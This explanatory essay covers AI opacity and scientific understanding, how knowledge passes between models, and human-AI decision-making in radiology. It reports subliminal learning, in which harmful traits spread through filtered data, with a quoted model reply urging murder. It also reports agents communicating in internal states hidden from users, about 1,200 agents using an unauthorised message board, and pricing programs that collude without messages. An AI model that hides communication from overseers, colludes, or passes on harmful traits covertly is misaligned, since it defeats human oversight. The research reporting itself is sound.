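This is more useful than a heat map because another laboratory can measure fragment lengths without the model. A difference in length also has a plausible biological explanation. DNA in a cell is wound around proteins, and the way the cell dies affects where the strand breaks.

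No independent team appears to have confirmed the finding yet, so the marker is still only a promising hypothesis. A team trying to confirm it would need to rule out an effect of how the blood was handled. If a sample stands too long before processing, white blood cells burst and release long pieces of DNA. A clinic that processed its patients' samples more slowly than those of its healthy volunteers would create a difference in DNA length that had nothing to do with Alzheimer's. Success in a second group of patients makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it, since both groups could have had the same flaw.

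### Is opacity the problem?

Philosophers disagree about what keeps a scientist with a successful network from understanding the world. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argued that understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. She rejected the more natural answer, that the scientist can't follow the network.

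She compares equally opaque models. One classifies photographs of skin lesions as cancerous or harmless. Dermatologists have plenty of evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to cancer, so the model can add to what they understand. Another guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its makers suggested that it had detected an effect of hormones before birth, but it might have been responding to grooming or camera angles. There is little evidence for the hormonal explanation, and seeing every step inside the network wouldn't supply the missing evidence.

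The retinal research partly supports her. The researchers established the five differences by measuring more eyes, not by following the network's calculations. But they wouldn't have known which 14 features to measure without first looking at what the network responded to, and the network's opacity made the link harder to investigate.

Beisbart argues that strong evidence linking a model to what it predicts isn't enough for understanding either. His main example is weather forecasting. In 2021 Weyn and colleagues trained 32 networks on past weather, with almost no meteorology built in, and together they forecast only slightly worse than a leading conventional model. Later networks have done better than conventional models. Suppose such a network correctly predicts a thunderstorm. According to Beisbart, a scientist understands why the storm happened only if she has an explanation that is at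 least roughly correct, has good reason to accept it, and can use it to reason about slightly different cases.

The network gives her only this argument: the weather was in a certain state this morning, the network's formula calculates later states from such states, and so there will be a storm. The formula might contain a law of nature or describe the causes, but she can't tell. She may have excellent evidence that the forecasts are right, and so little link uncertainty in one sense, but she still can't say why it rained.

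Beisbart also distinguishes this problem, rightly it seems, from opacity as Humphreys defined it. No one can follow every step of a conventional weather simulation, but its programmers put the equations of fluid flow into it, so scientists know that it contains an explanation. For a neural network, they lack a description of what it does in terms of the weather instead of its artificial neurons.

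Part of the disagreement is about the word "understanding". Beisbart accepts that networks can show how parts of a system are connected, and that scientists can learn about causes by running a model many times. In one study he discusses, Knüsel and Baumberger ran a climate model based on machine learning with and without the effect of human greenhouse gas emissions. The model reproduced the observed warming only when that effect was included. This suggests that emissions caused the warming, provided that the emissions input doesn't also stand in for another cause that the model leaves out. Scientists must already know a good deal about the climate to judge whether it does.

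In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), Eamon Duede separates the harmless uses of opaque models from the risky ones, using an old distinction between how scientists come up with an idea and how they justify it. In one of his examples, mathematicians working with DeepMind in 2021 trained a network to predict one property of a mathematical knot from several others, and it did far better than chance. They checked which of those other properties mattered most to the prediction, guessed a formula, found it was wrong, and proved a corrected version. The proof doesn't use the network, so the network's opacity doesn't affect whether the result is justified.

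Delavari and colleagues used their network in the same way. Their heat maps could have been meaningless, and the five differences would still stand, because the evidence for them is in the 400 photographs. The Alzheimer's marker can also stand or fall without Pleiades. But Duede's distinction gives no comfort to someone who uses the prediction itself, such as a forecaster who issues a storm warning or a doctor who treats a patient because a network found a tumour. She needs a reason to trust that prediction, and as the X-rays show, a good average score can hide a pattern of errors. (How doctors respond to such advice is a question in its own right.)

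### Theories nobody can follow

The physicist Matthew Schwartz thinks that scientists should stop expecting to understand. In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, Schwartz (2022) describes networks that identify top quarks, very short-lived particles, in collision debris much better than methods based on physicists' own ideas about what to measure. Physicists can extract a few familiar quantities from such a network, but the network always does better than those quantities alone. He believes that its power comes from what those quantities leave out, and that this part will grow.

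The retinal studies show this kind of gap, with researchers reaching 0.78 using features they could name and Google reaching 0.97. But neither case shows that the gap must grow. Once someone had worked out what to tell them, ophthalmologists went from guessing to competing with a small network in 15 minutes. Schwartz's prediction rests mainly on how fast networks are growing, but larger networks don't always learn more complicated ideas. The gap may also consist of many small corrections that people could list but would gain little from learning.

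In *The Industrialization of Research*, the computer scientist Jeannot (2026) is more worried than Schwartz by the same prospect. He fears that AI systems will produce theories that predict correctly but that no scientist can argue about, extend, or recognise as failing. People might then need AI to explain the theories as well as produce them.

None of the models described here contains such a theory, as far as anyone knows. The orbit model apparently had no general law at all, not even one in a form that people couldn't read. The loss that Jeannot describes could come about more simply, if scientists settle for models that predict well and stop looking for laws. By the 1830s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's law required. Urbain Le Verrier trusted the law and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the deviation. In 1846, observers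 in Berlin found Neptune close to that place. A model that had learned to predict the path of Uranus, deviations included, would have given astronomers no reason to look for another planet.

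## Can machines share knowledge that people cannot follow?

Nobody has extracted a general law from the model of planetary orbits, but anyone with its file of weights can copy the model in minutes, and the copy will predict orbits just as well. An astronomer, by contrast, has to put what she knows into words or show it to a student, and whatever she can't convey is lost when she dies. Copying is one of several ways to transfer what a machine has learned without anyone having to describe it.

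### Copying and averaging

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that copying gives machines a large advantage over people. Thousands of identical copies can study different data and then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. He thinks this is why a chatbot can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

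Suppose two copies of a network both have a certain weight at 0.50. One copy's data calls for raising it by 0.04, and the other's for lowering it by 0.02. The average is a rise of 0.01, so both copies move to 0.51. A single network that had seen both sets of data would have made the same change, because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients:

∇ ½(L₁ + L₂) = ½(∇L₁ + ∇L₂)

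Each copy therefore benefits from data it never processed. The equation holds only if the copies have the same weights when they compute their changes. Two networks that started with different random weights may store similar knowledge in different places, so averaging their weights usually produces a network that doesn't work.

For years, engineers have trained neural networks by having copies share what they learn. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes a Google image classifier that trained for about six months on 100 million labelled pictures. Many replicas ran on different processors. Each sent its gradient to a central server and got back new weights that reflected what all the replicas had found.

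In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that if the copies have a trillion connections, they exchange on the order of a trillion bits. He has elsewhere put a spoken sentence at about 100 bits, so one exchange would equal ten billion sentences. This comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because most of what they exchange is redundant. Yujun Lin and colleagues reported in 2017 that this kind of training could do without 99.9% of the gradient traffic. But even a thousandth of Hinton's figure would equal ten million sentences.

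A Korean opinion piece, OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*, objects that Hinton makes sharing between copies sound instantaneous, as if 10,000 people all knew something the moment one of them learned it. Language models in public use don't change their weights as they talk to people. Nearly all their learning happens before release, and a chatbot that seems to remember a user is rereading stored text. The article also asks what happens when one copy's data calls for raising a weight and another's for lowering it. Averaging the two changes produces a compromise, as ordinary training does when examples conflict. The objection about timing is fair, but it doesn't undermine the main argument, because copies can pool their experience during training and every released copy then has the result.

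Copying a network spreads its faults as efficiently as its skills. If a network that reads X-rays misses pneumonia more often in Black patients, every hospital that installs it will get the same pattern of errors, whereas doctors from different medical schools make different mistakes.

### Learning from wrong answers

Networks with different designs can't average their weights, but one can still learn from another by distillation, in which it is trained on the other's outputs. Hinton and colleagues thought researchers had been slow to see the possibilities of distillation because they identified a network's knowledge with its weights. Hinton's group preferred to think of that knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a network of any design can be trained to imitate.

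A teacher's outputs contain more than its answers. A network that looks at a photograph of a BMW might give a small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". Both are wrong, but the difference between them is information about what cars look like. To make such differences count in training, Hinton and colleagues soften the teacher's probabilities. A classifier first computes a score zᵢ, called a logit, for each possible answer, and then turns the logits into probabilities:

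qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Suppose the logits for the photograph are 6, 3 and 0:

| Answer | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 6 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Garbage truck | 3 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

At T = 1, the student learns little from the probabilities beyond the right answer, because the carrot's 0.002 hardly affects the loss. At T = 3, a third of the probability falls on the wrong answers, so the student has to learn that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot. The student trains at the same high temperature and runs at T = 1 after training.

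Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a large one at classifying handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test images. The small network made 146 when it trained only on the correct labels, but 74 when it also had to match the large network's softened probabilities. In another trial, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training images. It could still learn about 3s because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits indicated which of them looked a little like a 3. At first, the small network rated 3s as far too unlikely and got 133 of the 1,010 test 3s wrong. The researchers then raised its general tendency to answer "3" by the amount that gave the best test results, which reduced the errors to 14, or 98.6% correct.

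A person can understand a single hint, such as that a particular 2 resembles a 3. But the student learns from tens of thousands of hints, none of which states a rule. It can acquire the teacher's skill without people learning anything more about that skill.

### Owls in a list of numbers

Developers also train language models on text that other models have written. They can filter out text they don't want, which seems to give them control over what the student learns. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found a case in which filtering failed, and they called it subliminal learning. Their main experiment had four steps:

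1. They instructed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls. This was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers.
3. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They trained another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, and then asked it for its favourite animal.

The student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. In another version of the experiment, the teacher had harmful tendencies, and the researchers also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The article's title quotes a student from this version, replying to a user who said she had had enough of her husband. Cloud and colleagues reported that these students gave harmful answers to ordinary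 questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

The process that transferred a taste for owls can also transfer a skill. Cloud and colleagues added three extra outputs, with no assigned meaning, to a small digit-recognition network. One version of the network, the teacher, learned to recognise digits in the usual way. Another, the student, started from the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised more than half of real digits, compared with the tenth expected from guessing.

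They also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Call the shared starting weights θ₀, and suppose that training on the trait moves the teacher a small distance to θ₀ + Δ. On an unrelated input, the teacher's output changes by JΔ, where J lists how much the output changes as each weight changes. The student now takes one small step towards the teacher's new output. Gradient descent moves its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. Multiplying the two movements weight by weight and adding up the products gives

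Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input.

For example, suppose a network has two weights, and training on owls raised the teacher's first weight by 1 and its second by 2. An output unrelated to owls equals three times the first weight minus the second, so the teacher's output rises by 3 − 2 = 1. To match it, the student raises its first weight by 3 units for every unit it lowers its second. The second weight moves in the wrong direction, but 3 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 1 is positive, so on balance the student moves in the teacher's direction.

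If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, so the product can be negative and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem also covers only a single small step and gives no minimum for how much of the trait the student acquires.

### Does the student have to be a copy?

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the trait mostly did not pass between different models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI had apparently trained from the same starting weights.

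Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a list of numbers that pushes a model towards a trait when added to the model's internal state. They found that the instruction to love an animal acts largely like such a vector. The vector makes the teacher favour the animal and also slightly shifts which numbers the teacher writes, an incidental effect specific to that model. A student with the same weights can match those numbers by acquiring the same vector, and it then acquires the preference too. In another model, the same shift in numbers would correspond to a different vector.

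When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing numbers, the effect nearly vanished. Resetting the student's state along the vector it had learned removed a little over half of the preference, so a single vector may not explain all of it. Their account also predicts when transfer will fail. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector directly to the model had no effect, and students didn't pick up these preferences from numbers either.

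*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (August 2026) goes further and argues that a shared starting point is required. It treats the teacher as essentially a random network that scrambles its trait into numbers, so only a very similar network could unscramble them. On that view, lists from a teacher that loves tigers needn't resemble lists from one that loves lions. But Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes acquire a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one, and that related traits form clusters. This suggests that the scrambling isn't entirely random.

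*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested whether teacher and student need a shared start, using small open models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any student in the control group. Among those students, the median rise in probability was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, only 19% of students beat every control, and their median rise was 0.8 points. The effect can therefore occur without a shared start, but it is usually tiny.

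Tang and colleagues also looked for how the numbers carried the preference. They counted how often the teacher began a list with each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. In the Pythia models, the new lists still passed on between 40% and 92% of the preference, though in another family, OLMo, they passed on only 5% to 36%. Part of the preference is therefore carried by simple frequencies that anyone could count. But a person who noticed that the teacher wrote one number slightly too often would have no reason to connect it with owls.

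Cloud and colleagues asked language models to detect the trait in the lists, but the models failed. The trait may be easier to detect in the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies it without using the training data, by comparing the change in the student's weights with directions for particular words.

Another practical limit on subliminal learning is the amount of data it needs. Demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of generated examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). But Tang and colleagues found that when the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities, a few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, give about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

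### Passing states instead of sentences

All these methods change the student's weights, but models can also share information while they work on a problem. Developers often divide a task among several agents, which are language models that act on their own over many steps. The agents usually write to one another in ordinary language. Each token is a choice from perhaps 100,000 possibilities, so it carries at most 17 bits. The internal state that produces it might be 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 65,000 bits. Much of that capacity may go unused, but several groups have tried to send the state instead of the words.

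In 2025 Vignav Ramesh and Kenneth Li paused one model halfway through its layers, combined its internal state with that of a second model that had been given other information, and let the first model continue. They reported results up to 27% better than when the models exchanged text, using less than a quarter of the computation. That year Tianyu Fu and colleagues trained a small network to convert one model's cache, the numbers it stores and reuses for each token it has already processed, into a form that another model could use. They reported accuracy about 3 to 5% higher than with text, at roughly twice the speed.

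Also in 2025, Jiaru Zou and colleagues had a team of AI agents work together without exchanging text. Each agent reasons in internal states and passes its cache to the next, and only the last agent writes text. The researchers reported up to 14.6% higher accuracy than competing systems, with 71 to 84% fewer tokens.

These figures come from the developers, the largest are best cases, and the models were small open ones. The reduction in computation is probably more dependable than the gain in accuracy, because a model that doesn't write produces fewer tokens. Companies therefore have a reason to adopt the method even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

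A person using Zou and colleagues' system sees only the final answer, not the agents' discussion. If the agents had communicated in text, she could at least have noticed that one misread the question and the next repeated the mistake. Researchers could still apply a verbaliser or a Jacobian lens to the states that pass between agents, but she would depend on translations that often get details wrong.

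An AI system might also learn what another knows by studying its weights. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators claimed that GPT-6 Astra had done this. According to *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* in the Hindustan Times, Astra worked out from the weights alone that a network had been trained to play the video game Pong. It also repaired a fault in a small language model by editing its weights, and wrote the weights of a network that could play Go. The other models were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who wasn't involved, thinks Astra learned the skill from earlier human-led experiments. If the skill extends to large models, people could ask one system to explain another in words, but they would have to trust the explainer.

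### Languages that agents invent

Satwik Kottur and colleagues (2017) had already studied what happens when two agents have to work out their own language to play a guessing game. One agent could see an object's shape, colour and style, and the other had to find out two of these properties by asking questions. The symbols they used had no meaning at first, and the reward depended only on the final guess.

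With plenty of symbols available, the agent that could see gave each object its own symbol. The pair played almost perfectly with familiar objects, but a human observer would have needed the full codebook to follow them, and the code was little use for new objects. The researchers then cut the number of symbols and stopped this agent from remembering earlier questions, so it had to answer each question about colour or shape separately. The language became more like a human one, with symbols that combined in regular ways, and the agents did much better with new objects.

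Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel got a similar result with agents that moved around a simulated space and sent each other to landmarks. When training favoured a small vocabulary, the agents developed separate symbols for the action, the landmark and the agent that had to go there.

People shorten the words they use most, but machines don't do so automatically. In 2019 Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found that agents gave the most frequent items the longest messages, until the researchers penalised length. The human-like features in all these experiments came from limits that human speakers also face, such as a poor memory or the effort of talking. Agents that have large memories and can communicate with little effort need those features less.

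Agents that start with a human language can drift away from it. Pierucci and colleagues recount an experiment in which Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela rewarded agents that could already communicate in human language only for success at a task. The agents' messages departed from normal usage but still worked between them. Training the agents to preserve grammar and meaning as well reduced the drift. Pierucci and colleagues also describe other experiments in which a shared code made the agents' representations more alike and led them to emphasise the distinctions the code made.

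Messages in plain language can also be too numerous to follow. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised. The three investigators for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) could read these messages, and they also had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. But Pierucci and colleagues note that the quantity made it hard to reconstruct what had happened. At a minute per item, one person would need about 146 eight-hour days to go through the board, and the investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

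### Agents that don't pool what they know

Agents that share a language can still fail to tell each other what matters. In 2025 Yuxuan Li and colleagues adapted a test that psychologists use on committees. Each agent gets some facts that the whole group has and some that no other agent has, and the group can find the best option only by combining them. Groups of agents chose correctly about 30% of the time, while single agents that received all the facts at once did so about 81% of the time. The agents could mostly draw the right conclusion from the full set of facts, but the groups failed to pool them.

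Mert Cemri and colleagues, also in 2025, studied records of teams of agents at work and sorted their failures into 14 types in three groups: faults in system design, breakdowns between agents, and poor checking of results. In one breakdown, an agent that handled a phone app had the required username format but didn't send it to the agent in charge, which didn't request it. The login failed repeatedly, although either agent could have expressed the missing fact in a short sentence.

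Adding agents can make results worse when each step of a task depends on the one before. Yubin Kim and colleagues reported in December 2025 that on such tasks, every kind of team they tried did between 39% and 70% worse than a single agent. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, teams with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. These results come from 2025 models, and newer ones may well share information better. But a step that relies on all the earlier ones is hard to hand over, whether people or machines are doing the work.

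Agents can also agree on an answer without knowing whether it is right. Pierucci and colleagues describe a model by Tanaka in which agents repeatedly choose names for things and treat one another's choices as evidence. The population settles on a name even if no agent preferred it at first, because chance differences in the agents' choices get amplified. A thousand agents that give a supervisor the same answer may therefore all be repeating one agent's guess.

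### Coordination through prices

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that people can coordinate without pooling their knowledge. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he pointed out that an economy depends heavily on knowledge of particular times and places, such as a shipper's sense of which vessels will sail half empty. Nobody can collect this knowledge in one office, and some of it can't be put into statistics. In his example, a new use for tin appears or a tin mine closes. The price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing which of the two happened. Each uses his own know-how to decide where to save, and he never has to explain it to anyone.

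If this works for shippers, it might work for networks that can't state what they know. In 1988, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler drew on Hayek's argument to propose that programs buy and sell computing resources among themselves. In the 1990s, Eric Baum built the Hayek Machine, in which small programs bid for the right to make the next move in a block-stacking puzzle. The winner paid the previous holder, made its move and sold control to the next bidder, so a program made money only if it left the puzzle in a state that others would pay for. Programs that lost money were removed. Together, the survivors solved harder puzzles than earlier learning systems had, although no single program contained the solution.

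Language-model agents have made the idea practical on a larger scale. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect agents to trade with one another at speeds people can't directly oversee. They discuss auctions as a fair way to divide resources among agents, but warn that such an economy could suffer crashes and increase inequality.

Economists have also used Hayek's argument against enthusiasts who think a powerful enough AI system could plan an economy without prices. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela argued in 2023 that more computing power wouldn't help, because much of the knowledge a planner would need arises only as people trade. This objection applies to a single system meant to replace the market, and it leaves open whether many systems could trade in a market.

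Markets among machines have their own problems. A manufacturer who tries to manage with less tin soon finds out whether he can, and he loses money if he misjudged. But a hospital's agent that buys a diagnosis from another agent may not learn for years whether it was right, and until then an incompetent seller who sounds confident can earn as much as a competent one. Prices also leave out harm to anyone who isn't part of the deal. Even when prices coordinate machines well, they give a supervisor little information. A supervisor can't tell from a rise in the price of tin whether a mine has closed.

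Prices can also end up too high. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than competing firms would. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then gradually raised them again, which made undercutting unprofitable. The programs could not send messages, so an investigator would have found no messages recording an agreement between them.

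## How do people decide when they cannot follow the machine's reasons?

An investigator of the pricing programs would have had only their prices as evidence. Many doctors are in a similar position when a diagnostic program gives them an answer without its reasons and they still have to decide about a patient. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes how 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital dealt with this.

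### A circle on a scan

The researchers observed three departments for ten months, starting in January 2019, and recorded more than 1,000 diagnoses. One department looked for lung cancer and another for breast cancer. The third estimated the age of children's bones, which helps doctors decide whether to treat slow growth with hormones. Each department had a neural-network tool that had roughly matched radiologists in published tests. The doctors always formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result.

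In all three departments, the tool's result differed from the doctor's opinion in most cases, and the doctors found this frustrating because they couldn't tell why. Only the lung radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses.

The doctors' tool drew circles around possible nodules, small lumps that may be cancerous. When it circled a spot they had passed over, they went back to the scan, zoomed in and changed the contrast. They also scrolled through the neighbouring slices to tell a nodule, which ends abruptly, from a blood vessel, which continues from one slice to the next, and checked the patient's older scans to see whether the spot had grown. One doctor checked three unexpected circles this way, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. He found his own reasons for accepting or rejecting each one and never learned why the tool had drawn them.

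The breast radiologists each looked at images from more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes per patient. Their tool marked many harmless calcium deposits, and they usually glanced at the marks and dismissed them. If the tool added two marks per patient and each mark took a minute to check properly, checking them all would take a radiologist more than three hours a day.

The bone-age doctors compared one X-ray of a child's hand with a textbook that had a picture for each year of age, while the tool gave results such as 11 years and 8 months. When their estimate differed from the tool's, they could only look at the same X-ray and pictures again. One doctor said they might disagree with the tool if it was relying on the wrist bones, but nobody knew whether it was. Heat maps were possible for this tool, but the hospital's version didn't include them.

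Nobody knows whether the lung patients did better as a result, because the researchers had no data on patients' later health. The breast radiologists may have been right to ignore most of the marks. The departments also differed in their tools, images and workload, so we can't tell from the study which difference mattered most. But the study does show that doctors can use an unexplained answer when it directs them to evidence they can judge themselves and they have time to look.

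### Worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to test whether people working with AI do better than either alone. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is large.

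On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same design for different tasks, with an AI system that was equally accurate in both:

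| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would have been right about 88% of the time for reviews and 95% for birds. People came close to that limit with birds, so they must have been good at telling when to trust the AI. With reviews, they would have done better by always accepting its answer. People who can barely recognise a fake review are also badly placed to notice when the AI misjudges one.

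The kind of task mattered too. People and machines working together did worse than the better of the two alone on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options (effect size −0.27), and better on creative work such as writing or making images (0.19). The gain on creative work was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the machine, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the machine each made the whole decision and the person then chose between their answers.

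These averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace because the results varied enormously between experiments. The experiments are also old by the standards of AI. Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher, told Radiology Today that the evidence on doctors' biases comes from fairly narrow tools and that more general models might produce different results. His point is reasonable, though he has an interest in the answer because he co-founded a company that makes such a model.

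### Giving the machine a different job

More recent trials suggest that the problem persists with modern models. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73% for their diagnoses, compared with 85% for those who got the unaltered advice. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to check its output. The trial was small, and planted errors may be harder or easier to spot than natural ones.

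The best results come from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 105,934 women. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 9 or less, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In 2025 the researchers reported that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, against 5.0 with ordinary screening, and that the radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

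Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. A better test is how many cancers doctors diagnose between screenings, because screening missed some of them. In January 2026 the researchers reported 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial established that the AI group was not appreciably worse.

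The radiologists in this trial had no more insight into the program's reasons than those Lebovitz and colleagues observed, but the work was divided differently. The program was used mainly to decide how much human attention each image got. In a July 2025 editorial, Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol proposed dividing the work more widely, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). Under the options listed in Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology*, AI could gather the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan, draft the report afterwards, or handle routine cases alone and pass on the difficult ones.

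This may become more important as the tools improve. Knowable Magazine describes AI as already matching or exceeding radiologists' performance, and in the meta-analysis, human-AI combinations did worst when the AI alone outperformed the human alone. But only 3 of the 106 experiments had divided the work in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, an estimate far too uncertain to rule out a loss.

Dividing the work can also weaken the skills of the people who are supposed to take over the difficult cases. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost some skill by relying on the AI, although other changes at the centres could also explain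 the drop.

### When an explanation helps

Explanations may not help people catch a machine's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with explanations and experiments without them. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviews some studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. In one of these, the explanation had no connection with how the algorithm worked.

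One reason is that an explanation often looks equally convincing whether the answer is right or wrong. A heat map that highlights the top of the left lung will look much the same in both cases. Bayes' rule shows why this makes it useless for catching errors:

odds that the answer is right, given a convincing explanation = odds beforehand × P(convincing | right) / P(convincing | wrong)

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, so the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. If 90% of its explanations are convincing whether the answer is right or wrong, a convincing explanation leaves the odds at 4 to 1, and a user who feels more confident after reading it is mistaken. If 90% of the explanations for right answers are convincing but only 30% of those for wrong answers are, a convincing explanation raises the odds to 12 to 1, and an unconvincing one lowers the chance that the answer is right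 to about 36%.

Even an accurate account of a model can distract people. In 2021 Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. Those who could see exactly how the model calculated its prices were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, perhaps because they had too much to read.

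People also have to decide whether checking is worth the effort. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues studied this by giving people mazes and an AI system that sometimes named the wrong exit. On easy mazes, an explanation made little difference, since people could quickly check the answer themselves. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the system also highlighted its route, because following a drawn line is much quicker than solving the maze. People also relied less blindly on the system when a correct answer earned them more money.

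Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in the same year that explanations rarely help people decide well unless they make it possible to verify the answer. For example, if a program says that 8,051 isn't a prime number, a user has to trust it or try many divisions. If it adds that 8,051 = 83 × 97, she can check the answer in a minute, however the program found the factors. An explanation used this way has to be easy to check, but it needn't be faithful to the program's method. People tend to confuse this use with learning how a system works, which does require a faithful explanation.

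The circles on the lung scans did the second job well, though they explained nothing. Most medical predictions have no counterpart to the two factors. A five-year risk of heart attack, for instance, can't be confirmed by looking at anything available today. (Some researchers hope to make hard answers cheaper to check by having models debate one another.)

A user also needs enough knowledge to see what is wrong with a bad explanation. RT Medical, a medical imaging company, describes a study in which explanations helped readers who could criticise them and harmed those who couldn't. The company recommends that doctors write down their own opinion before they consult a model. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested similar measures in 2021, including making people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. With these measures, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when they only got an explanation,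 but they liked these versions of the system least. Deciding first isn't enough by itself, since the radiologists working on breast imaging and bone age also did so and still made little use of their tools.

### Aspirin and short rules

Explanations of a machine's reasoning often fail, and the philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should ask for accuracy instead. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. London thinks they were right to use both because they had good evidence that the drugs worked. He adds that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment backed by a good explanation may be more dangerous than one backed by a good trial.

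After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s gave them drugs that suppress such beats. The reasoning was easy to follow, but a trial published in 1989 found that patients who took either of two such drugs died more often than those who took a placebo.

London wants regulators to restrict even an accurate program to the specific tasks on which researchers have tested it. This condition is demanding because a network's accuracy can change with the camera or the hospital, whereas an aspirin tablet is the same everywhere. A good overall record can also hide harm, as it did with aspirin. Doctors had given it to children for decades before studies in the early 1980s linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness. But researchers found that link by counting cases, without understanding the mechanism, so London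 could reasonably say that this example supports his view too.

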